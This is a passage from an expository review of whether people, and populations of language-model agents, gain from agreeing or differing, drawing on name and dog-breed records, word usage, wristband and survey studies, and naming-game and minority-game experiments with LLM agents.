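In all of these experiments, the experimenters decide whether people gain from agreeing or from differing, which the theory leaves open. The results show how people respond to those incentives, but not which incentives people have when they discuss immigration or a colleague's plan. Choosing between the two payoff tables for such discussions therefore requires other evidence.

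Judd and colleagues paid people by the group's result, so a student whose colour already differed from all her neighbours' still had a reason to change it if that helped somebody else. In the plain different-view game she would have no such reason. Centola and colleagues, and Oprea and colleagues, paid people for each meeting, so their experiments are closer to the theory in this respect.

People also have no convictions about what name to give a stranger's face. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to an established behaviour could make people less likely to change. When they gave the simulated people in their model a bias towards the old convention, the minority needed to change it was only slightly larger. But a small bias is a poor model of a religious or political conviction, and no name in the task was more accurate than another. The results therefore seem most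 relevant to choices such as which word to use for a group of people, where the main benefit comes from using the same word as others.

Most of the tasks also leave out the middle position. *Escape from fraught states in a coordination game* describes an experiment in which seven players moved sliders that could stop anywhere between two ends. But the goal was for all seven to reach the same end, so the middle was only a point on the way there.

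The experiments record what people do, which can differ from what they want. In every round of the experiment by Kearns and colleagues, some students preferred red and others preferred blue. So in each of the 55 rounds that ended in unanimity, some students displayed the colour they did not prefer. The displayed colours alone would have wrongly suggested that all 36 students had the same preference.

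## Records of real choices

Anyone who studies choices outside the laboratory has to infer the payoffs from the choices. Birth registers, dog registrations and digitised books record how popular each option was in each year, and the theory predicts how that popularity changes when people gain from agreeing and when they gain from differing.

### A test based on growth rates

With two views, the replicator equation predicts that the odds of A, *x*/(1 − *x*), grow at a relative rate of *u* − *v*, the difference between the two payoffs. This difference is 2*x* − 1 with same-view payoffs and 1 − 2*x* with different-view payoffs. A graph of the growth rate against *x*, the share of A, is therefore a straight line that slopes up if people gain from agreeing and down if they gain from differing. A preference bonus for A raises the line without changing its slope. If people copy one another at random,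 the line is flat.

With many options, the relative growth rate of an option's share is the option's payoff minus the average payoff, so the slope still has the same meaning. Frequency dependence is called positive when an option's popularity helps it grow and negative when popularity holds it back.

Answers to a single two-option question are poor evidence of whether people gain from agreeing or from differing. If support for a view rises steadily for thirty years, it passes each level of popularity only once, and anything else that changed in those years could explain how fast it grew at each level. First names are much better evidence, because parents choose among thousands of them at once and many names pass through the same level of popularity in different decades.

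### Baby names and dog breeds

Newberry and Plotkin applied this test to names in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021). The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022 uses American records of 291 million births from 1936 to 2018, with more than 104,000 different names.

Newberry and Plotkin's model treats each year's names as a random draw. A name's chance in the draw is proportional to the number of babies who received it the year before, multiplied by a factor eˢ, where *s* depends only on how common the name is. They sort names into ranges of popularity (1 to 2 per 10,000 births, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) and find the value of *s* for each range that makes the recorded history most likely. At those values, the model's expected number of babies from each range over the whole period equals the number in the records. New names keep arriving and taking a share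 of births, so even a name with no disadvantage slowly loses share. The results therefore give growth rates relative to the value of *s* at which a name would just keep its share.

The effect is small, so the method can detect it only across many names and decades. American names at 1 in 10,000 births grow by 1.4 per cent a year on average, and names above 1 in 100 decline by 1.6 per cent. A name at 1 in 10,000 goes to about 360 babies a year, so growth of 1.4 per cent adds about five babies. By Newberry and Plotkin's estimate of the randomness in the data, chance alone typically moves the number by more than 50 from one year to the next.

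France, Norway and the Netherlands show a pattern similar to that of the United States. In all four countries, names go from growth to decline at between 8 and 32 births per 10,000, although the largest population is nearly 70 times the smallest. The countries are largely separate tests, since 87 per cent of the American names appear in neither the French nor the Norwegian records.

Growth falls as names become more popular, as different-view payoffs predict, but not in the pattern the simplest such payoff implies. If parents simply gained whenever their child met someone with another name, a name's payoff would be 1 minus its share, which falls ten times as much between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In the American records, growth falls by roughly the same amount, about 1.5 percentage points a year, for each tenfold rise in popularity. Parents seem to respond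 to proportional differences in popularity, even among names that few children have.

Biblical names grow faster than other names at every level of popularity, so their line of growth against popularity is higher, as it would be with a preference bonus. Under different-view payoffs, a bonus raises the share at which an option settles. Consistent with this, biblical names make up nearly 40 per cent of names in the most popular range and only 2 per cent in the least popular. On the American line, a growth advantage of half a percentage point a year would roughly double the popularity at which a name stops growing.

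Boys' names grow about 0.66 percentage points a year faster than equally popular girls' names. Newberry and Plotkin say this is because new girls' names appear more often than new boys' names and take births from existing ones. Faster growth therefore does not always mean that people like the options more.

Dependence on popularity is also a weak force compared with fads. At 1.4 per cent a year, a rare name would need 50 years to double its share. *What's in a name?* (2022), the University of Michigan's account of the research, describes much faster changes: Linda fell steeply after peaking in the late 1940s, and Maverick took off after the film *Top Gun* in 1986. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) compare the rise and fall of a name to an infection with delay and memory. They find that outside events very rarely affect names, so Maverick is probably an exception.

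Dog owners show a stronger version of the same pattern. In 80 years of American Kennel Club registrations, covering 153 breeds and more than 50 million dogs, the rarest breeds grew by an average of 16 per cent a year while the most common slowly declined. Some breeds also boomed and then collapsed, such as greyhounds in the 1940s and Rottweilers in the 1990s.

British parents sometimes make a familiar name distinctive by changing its spelling. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice* reports that Rebekah, Aimee and Ashleigh rose in popularity after Rebecca, Amy and Ashley. Parents who choose such spellings resemble the people in Golman and colleagues' model, who want to be similar to others but identical to none of them. About 4 per cent of the names in two decades of British records appear in only one year, including Abygayle and Abaigael.

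### Words

Speakers have an obvious reason to use the same words as each other, and their choices reflect it. In *Dominant words rise to the top by positive frequency-dependent selection*, Pagel, Beaumont and colleagues (2019) used interviews in which more than 2,000 Americans gave their words for everyday things. For each of 418 meanings, they compared several explanations of how many people used each word. Speakers might copy at random, some words might be inherently better, or speakers might favour common words out of proportion to their use.

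The last explanation, positive frequency dependence, was the most probable for 74 of the 418 meanings, including axle, towel and syrup. In most of these, nearly everyone used the same word. Inherent advantages fitted better where two or three words shared the lead, such as "sweet potato" and "yam". Random copying did best where many words were in use, but some other force was more probable for over 91 per cent of meanings. The interviewers had chosen topics on which they expected regional variation, so a single dominant word is probably more common in the whole vocabulary than in this sample.

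These results come from how words are distributed among speakers at one time, so they are less direct evidence than a growth rate. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, followed 2,541 spellings and expressions through books from 1800 to 2008 and found that one norm can replace another without any gain from matching.

In their model, a share *c* of each year's writers are committed to one form and never change. Of the others, a share γ follow an authority, such as the Royal Spanish Academy or the publishers of American dictionaries. The rest use each form as often as it already occurs. The fitted values imply very different speeds:

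| Change | γ | *c* | Time to cover half the remaining distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 Spanish spellings that the Academy reformed | 0.2 | 0.006 | 3 years |
| 900 American spellings in dictionaries | 0.02 | 0.003 | 30 years |
| Spanish past subjunctive, from *-se* to *-ra*, 1,571 verbs | about 0 | 0.005 | 140 years |
| 46 American expressions replacing British ones in the US | about 0 | 0.002 | 350 years |

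The Spanish subjunctive is a useful test case because its two forms are equivalent and no authority chose between them. The *-ra* form accounted for about 20 per cent of uses in 1800 and about 80 per cent two centuries later. In a well-mixed population with same-view payoffs, a form that starts at 20 per cent dies out unless it has a preference bonus above 0.6. In the model by Amato and colleagues, the rise of *-ra* requires only half a per cent of writers to always use it. Linguists have found that speakers who prefer *-ra* tend to use it exclusively.

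A researcher could in principle tell the two explanations apart by how fast *-ra* spread at each stage. With a bonus and same-view payoffs, it would spread slowly at first and speed up as it approached half of all uses. If a few committed writers drove the change instead, *-ra* would gain fastest at the start, when most uses were still *-se*.

Popularity can also help an option at one level and hurt it at another. Newberry (2018), in *Null Models For Cultural And Social Evolution*, reports both effects in names, dog breeds and the use of rare languages.

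### Tastes that people drop

Payoffs may depend on who holds a taste as well as on how many people do. Berger and Heath (2008), in *Who Drives Divergence?*, tested this at Stanford University with yellow wristbands that raised money for cancer research. They sold 38 in one dormitory and 38 in a control dormitory across campus. A week later they sold 36 in a dormitory next to the first. Residents of this neighboring dormitory took part in extra academic activities and had a reputation as "geeks".

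Over the following days, the number of wearers in the first dormitory fell by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the control dormitory (*p* = 0.05). Boredom should have affected both dormitories equally. Students in the first dormitory rated their neighbours as less like themselves than residents of other dormitories were, but did not dislike them.

In terms of the payoff tables, these students seem to gain from matching people like themselves and from differing from people unlike them. A campus-wide count would have shown only that the wristbands became more popular and then lost some of their wearers, which looks like negative frequency dependence. Berger and Heath concede that the experiment does not fully rule out that explanation, since students in the first dormitory also saw more wristbands than students in the control dormitory did.

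A further experiment, on junk food, distinguished what people like from what they want others to see them choose. Some undergraduates read in an article that undergraduates ate the most junk food on campus, and others read that graduate students did. All of them later chose snacks. Those who had read about graduate students chose less junk food than the others, but only when other people could see their choices.

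### Opinions in surveys

The models are harder to test on political and moral views than on names, because a survey question offers only a few answers. A single trend can do little to test them. For example, support for legal same-sex marriage in Gallup's US polls rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021 and has stayed near that level.

Different-view payoffs with a preference bonus of 0.4 for supporters fit better than same-view payoffs, since they predict a rise from any lower starting point to a stable share of exactly 70 per cent. Same-view payoffs can also produce the rise if the bonus is above 0.46, which puts the tipping share below 27 per cent, but support should then have continued towards 100 per cent.

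But Americans are unlikely to hold views on same-sex marriage in order to disagree with the people they meet. The population may instead consist of two camps with different preferences who mostly talk to their own side. In 2025, Gallup found support for same-sex marriage at 88 per cent among Democrats and 41 per cent among Republicans. Two such camps can coexist even if everybody likes to agree. Younger voters also replaced older ones who died over those decades, which changes poll results without anybody changing their mind.

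An opinion can lose support because it succeeded. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, after finding that Americans' support for more defence spending fell when the government increased it. People dropped the demand because it had been met rather than because many others shared it, so the decline only resembles negative frequency dependence.

Surveys may also understate any wish to be different, because people usually answer them in private. In the junk food experiment, that wish affected only choices that others could see.

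### Why growth rates do not settle the payoffs

Dog breeds are the clearest case in which another motive produces the same curve. Rottweilers rose at one time and fell at another from the same level of popularity, which could not happen if growth depended on popularity alone. Newberry and Plotkin therefore simulated owners who prefer novelty. Each new breed is slightly more attractive than the one before, and owners do not care how many others have it. A new breed grows because it starts out rare and more attractive than average. By the time it is common, newer breeds are more attractive, so it declines.

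With an improvement of about 1 per cent a year, the simulation reproduced both the falling curve and the booms and collapses in the real registrations. Owners who want to be different and owners who want something new can therefore produce the same average growth rates. Newberry and Plotkin accept this, and present their curve as the average effect of popularity, whatever causes it.

Random copying is a simpler alternative. Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, showed that it explains the distribution of American baby names in every decade of the twentieth century, with a few very common names and many rare ones. But a snapshot of popularity is weak evidence about its cause, because several other processes can produce identical distributions, as the review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* notes. Kessler and colleagues found that changes in names over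 time are almost entirely systematic, even though the distribution resembles the result of pure chance. Newberry and Plotkin's growth rates also rule out random copying in all four countries. Pagel and colleagues' evidence on words is more open to this objection because it consists of snapshots.

Chance variation can make a name's growth seem to depend on its popularity. Suppose an average of ten babies a year receive a certain name. A year with 14 will usually be followed by a fall and a year with six by a rise, so popularity seems to reduce the name's growth even though its underlying popularity hasn't changed. Newberry and Plotkin measured this bias by building artificial records in which every name's underlying popularity stayed constant. For the American names they report, the bias was at most 0.08 percentage points a year, far below the effect they found. It was larger for rarer names,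 which is one reason they leave out names with a frequency below 1 in 10,000.

Shared circumstances are harder to deal with. Karjus points out in *Selection above the baseline* that a word can become more common just because people talk more about its topic. Similarly, a whole town may turn against a factory because residents influenced one another, or because they all smelled the smoke.

The economist Charles Manski called a closely related difficulty the reflection problem. Suppose that each person's support for a policy equals α + β*m*, where *m* is the average support in the town, β is the strength of social influence and α is the effect of everything else. Averaging over the town gives *m* = α + β*m*, so *m* = α/(1 − β). An average of 0.6 could therefore come from no social influence (α = 0.6, β = 0) or from strong influence (α = 0.3, β = 0.5). The average affects the residents but also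 consists of their views, much as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it.

Data from many towns help only if something changes opinion in one part of a population without directly affecting the rest. Berger and Heath created such a change by choosing which dormitory got wristbands and when. Researchers can't assign baby names this way, but a survey could tell a random half of its respondents how popular a view is and then compare the two halves' answers.

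## Experiments with populations of language models

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers build a population from one model by running many copies, called agents, each with its own instructions and its own record of past meetings. The instructions, or prompt, state the payoffs, so the experimenter decides whether agents gain from agreeing or from differing, as in a laboratory experiment. The experimenter can also easily run the same agents without any reward to see how often they agree anyway.

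### One set of questions, three rewards

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 Americans 12 open questions, such as to name a colour, a month or any city in the world. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if a randomly chosen participant of their own kind gave the same answer, and the rest earned it if that participant gave a different one. People could win a dollar, while the models were told only that there was a reward. Each model answered each question 50 times under each rule, with no memory of its earlier answers.

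The table gives the chance that two participants name the same thing:

| | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

People and models both move in the direction that the payoffs favour. But copies of a model already agree 58 per cent of the time without a reward, and a reward for matching adds only 14 points, compared with 17 for people. Most of the agreement between copies therefore comes from tendencies they share. How much depends on the wording of the prompts, because those that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the prompt without a reward, agreement fell to 45 per cent in the 14 models still available. Compared with that figure, the reward adds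 about 28 points.

The reward also changes which answer the models give. When asked for a positive number, they answered 1 about 6 per cent of the time without a reward and about 79 per cent of the time when they were rewarded for matching. The rewarded models converged much as Schelling's students did when they settled on Grand Central Station.

Differing ought to be easy with this many options. Two participants who each pick one of *n* options at random match with probability 1/*n*, which is 8 per cent for months and 4 per cent for letters, compared with 50 per cent when there are only two views. When trying to differ, people did about as well as random choice would suggest, but copies of a model did much worse. The models' written reasoning shows that they usually looked for an obscure answer, but copies that search in the same way tend to find the same one. Copies of one model, Gemma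 3 27B, agreed over 90 per cent of the time under all three rules.

The models could have differed more often than they did. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed 12 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the same models in the main experiment. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement under all three rules, which helped copies to differ but made it harder for them to match. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself reduced agreement by only two percentage points. Pairing it with a different model had a far larger effect, as the last row of the table shows.

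### Conventions that form over many meetings

In a naming game, agents repeatedly meet in pairs and succeed when they use the same name. Centola and colleagues' participants played this game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that well-mixed populations of LLM agents settle on shared conventions without central direction. They also found that a population can favour a convention even when its members show no preference for it when tested alone.

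Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, moved the game onto networks of 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each linked to three others. In every round one linked pair met, and both agents chose one of ten letters. Each earned 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent saw its score and its last 2, 5 or 10 meetings, including what its partners had chosen. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 simulations of 1,600 rounds each.

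If a partner will choose a letter with probability *b*, the average reward for choosing it is 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) = 150*b* − 50. This increases with *b*, so the best response is the letter that partners have used most often, whatever the size of the reward. This rule described the agents' choices better than a rule of repeating whatever has rewarded them best. The agents thus behaved much like Centola's participants, who also responded to a remembered sample of choices.

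By the end, most meetings were successful, though longer memories reduced success:

| Meetings remembered | Networks with short paths | Networks with long paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

An agent takes part in a meeting about once every eight rounds, so its memory of ten meetings goes back about 80 rounds and includes letters that its neighbours have since dropped.

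Pairs can match often even when the population is divided. The networks with long paths, most of which contain tight clusters, kept more letters in use at every memory length. With a memory of ten, they settled after about 190 rounds, compared with 615 for the others, but on several letters at once. The agents in their clusters had no reason to change, like the two groups of six that never agree in the theory of networks. Agents that connected different parts of a network matched less often than others in the same network.

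### Agreement without a reward

Agents can also reach consensus when nothing in the prompt rewards it. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, gave each of 50 to 150 agents a list of words. At each step, a speaker proposes a word from its list, and the listener's model accepts it by answering yes or rejects it by answering no. If the model accepts the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If it rejects the word, the listener adds it to its list. In the classic version of the game, the listener always accepts a word that is already on its list and always rejects one that is not. A language model makes mistakes, so it accepts a word on its list with probability π and a word not on its list with probability φ.

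For two words in a large population, De Nobili and colleagues show that the more common word gains ground if

3π − 2φ > 1.

Otherwise the population stays mixed. Mistral 7B followed the classic rule almost exactly, which puts the left-hand side at about 3. Llama 3.1 8B, at the highest temperature, accepted known words about 55 per cent of the time and at first accepted unknown words almost as often. This puts the left-hand side at about 0.65, so no word could pull ahead until the model accepted unknown words less often. Phi-3 14B made almost no mistakes with unknown words but failed to accept a quarter or more of the known ones. De Nobili and colleagues summarise their results as consensus in every case, but at the lowest temperature Phi-3 populations had not reached it when the simulations stopped after 175,000 steps.

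Agents reach consensus in this game because they delete all their other words after a successful meeting. This rule works like a payoff for holding the same view, since the more common word spreads at the expense of the rarer one, but no agent gains anything by agreeing.

Agents that run on one model may also share an opinion from the start. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues measured this in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) by having 25 agents discuss four contested topics over ten rounds. All the agents in a run used the same small open model. Each had a persona with an assigned opinion, and the opinions were balanced around neutral. The agents got no reward for agreeing. In a control run, the same agents wrote for ten rounds but saw only their own earlier text. A separate model rated every text on a scale from strongly against to strongly for.

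In the control runs, where agents never heard from one another, the variance in their opinions still fell by 44 per cent on average. The groups that conversed ended with less variance than their controls in 98 of 108 comparisons, so conversation reduced it further. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. If the agents had averaged their opinions, a balanced group would have converged on the middle.

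Payoffs for agreeing could also move a balanced group to one side, but which side would be a matter of chance. A bias in the model would favour the same side each time. Repeating a topic with different starting groups can therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also checked for shared bias, using 2,000 prompts without any history. The agents chose the ten letters about equally often, so they showed no noticeable initial bias. A bias could still appear later, for example if agents drop one letter sooner than another after a failed meeting. Ashery and colleagues' result suggests that such biases matter, which fits the theory, where even a small preference bonus can decide which consensus wins. In naming games, then, the rewards can explain why one convention wins, while a weak bias in the model may determine which one.

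Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed 240 of the recorded histories to two models from other companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each chose the same letter as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on a quirk of Gemini, but weak evidence about whether the models share a bias, because any player who follows the most common letter in the history would often make the same choice.

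### Agents that gain from differing

Ballestero and colleagues give an example of why a company might want its software to differ from a competitor's. Two firms use agents to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both study the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and 69 per cent of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 73 per cent if they study different documents.

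Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested what happens when many competitors use the same strong model. They had 11 agents play the minority game, in which those on the smaller side win. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, as well as its own recent choices and payoffs. Winners earned 1 and losers lost 1. The table shows average payoffs per round over the second half of 100 rounds:

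| Agents on the stronger model | Payoff of the stronger | Payoff of the weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Eleven players who choose by tossing coins would each lose 0.25 a round on average, or 0.09 if they split as evenly as possible. Agents on the weaker model did about as well as coin-tossers. A population that ran entirely on the stronger model did worse, with an average of 3.3 agents on the winning side, compared with 4.1 for coin-tossers.

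Chong and colleagues explain the change with a simple calculation. Suppose that each weaker agent picks a certain side with probability 1/2 + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability *q*. If a share *f* of the population runs on the stronger model, the two tendencies cancel out when (1 − *f*) · 2ε = *f*(2*q* − 1), or

*f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1).

Below this share the stronger model wins by going against the crowd, but above it there are enough stronger agents to form the crowd themselves. Their estimates of ε = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737 put the share at 14 per cent, and in the experiment the advantage disappeared at about 13 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because each line of the table rests on only two or three runs and the prediction could plausibly lie anywhere from 7 to 25 per cent. The loss with six agents also doesn't prove that the stronger model was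 predicting what the crowd would do, since six agents out of 11 that follow any shared rule will usually be in the majority.

These results break an assumption behind much of the theory, that people revise their views separately. In the agent population that ran entirely on the stronger model, the choices of two agents had an average correlation of 0.16. With a correlation of ρ, the split between the sides varies as much as it would with

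*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent players. Eleven such agents are therefore equivalent to about four independent ones. At the same correlation, 1,000 agents would be equivalent to only about six. The replicator equation relies on chance effects averaging out in a large population. Among similar agents they may never do so, however many agents there are.

Players in the standard minority game have different tables of rules, so their choices can largely cancel out, but copies of one model have much less variety. Chong and colleagues tried to add variety by giving every agent a private random number each round, but the agents made little use of it. The stronger model's choices matched the obvious rule (pick A if the number is below one half) 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and it did not regain its advantage.

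*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports overcrowding in very small groups that play the El Farol game. In one comparison, four agents shared a resource with room for two. Each agent earned 1 for going when at most two went or for staying away when more than two went, and lost 1 otherwise. Agents saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. Groups on larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups on smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents that decided by coin toss would overload it in 31 per cent of rounds.

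The coin is a good standard for safety, but the payoffs favour going more often than a coin flip would. An agent that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, and an agent that stays away wins only if all three go. These chances are equal when each agent goes with probability 0.65, and the resource is then overloaded 57 per cent of the time. The smaller models were therefore close to this mixed equilibrium, and only the larger ones went more often than their payoffs justified. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts.

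Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The prompt gave them no payoff or task. Agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable, meaning that fewer than 12 agents were there, and all agents could talk to others nearby. In ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. At each step, 76.5 per cent of the agents inside chose to stay put when the bar was not crowded, compared with 42.4 per cent when it was.

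The agents all acted at the same time, but none could cross the grid in one step. This probably helped prevent the swings between a packed and an empty bar, as gradual revision does in the theory. The agents also had different memories and neighbours, so they were not all responding to the same information.

### Seeing and talking to others

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how much agents could see of each other's past choices. Ten agents running on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, played six games of 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With all 90 links, every agent could see the past choices of every other agent.

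In the stag hunt, an agent that chose hare always got 12. An agent that chose stag got 20 if all ten did so and nothing otherwise, so it should choose stag only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other nine will. The groups earned at least 80 per cent of the maximum even with no links, and adding links made no significant difference. The prompt may have made coordination easier by telling every agent that they would all earn far more by coordinating on stag.

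In the El Farol game, agents earned 10 points at the bar if fewer than seven came, lost 2 if it was crowded, and earned 1 at home. A group could earn at most 64 points a round. Groups earned about 15 a round without links and about 10 with all 90 links, the same as if everyone had always stayed at home. Agents tended to do the opposite of what the agents they observed had just done. The more they saw of the same choices, the more they moved together, as people do when everyone takes their best response at once.

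Network shape also affected earnings in the El Farol game, and groups earned the least when the network was two tight clusters joined by a bridge. In the theory, people who gain from differing can settle into an even mix inside each cluster. But in this game an agent's payoff depended on the choices of all ten agents, and it mostly saw those of its own cluster, which were a poor guide to what the whole group did.

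In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on 0 or 1, or to choose groups so that no two neighbours were in the same one. Agents could message their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, and then each gave a final answer. Ten models available in May 2025 solved the agreement task in 67 to 100 per cent of cases and the differing task in 5 to 62 per cent. By comparison, the students in Judd and colleagues' experiment solved all but one of their 36 rounds across both tasks.

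Two features of the design may have widened the gap. Neighbours that decided at the same moment could both take the same free group. An agent that chose alone could always find a free one, because there was always one more group than the largest number of neighbours any agent had. The agreement task may have been too easy, because copies of a model that share a habit of answering 1 would agree without exchanging any messages. Judd and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the colours separately for each student.

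### Agents as stand-ins for people

In most simulations of opinion, the modeller specifies how people revise their views. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave their language-model agents only payoffs and a history, and the agents still responded to a remembered sample and formed local conventions. This gives the theory some support, but the models learned from text written by people, which probably included accounts of these games. Takata and colleagues replaced "El Farol Bar" with "Bar" in the prompt, and the agents' behaviour did not fundamentally change. This makes it less likely that the agents were reacting to the famous name, though they could still have recognised the puzzle.

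The agents are poorer models of how opinions are spread across a population. Fadel and colleagues found that agents lost much of their assigned disagreement just by restating their views to themselves, whereas people with firm convictions would be unlikely to change their views this way. Giving agents different personas does not make them as varied as people either. Ballestero and colleagues based personas on the age, occupation, education and other traits of their human participants, but when rewarded for differing, copies of a model still agreed far more often than people did.

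Agents' choices also depend on wording, which the payoff tables leave out. In Mori and Johnson's experiment, three agents with the same personality shared a resource with room for one. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds and optimists in 89 per cent, although the payoffs were the same. Ilami and Heydari described the bar as usually the better choice because agents mostly stayed at home under a more neutral description. Wording affects human participants too, but nobody has shown that the same words affect them in the same way, so a result from agents needs a test with people before it can count as evidence about human opinion.
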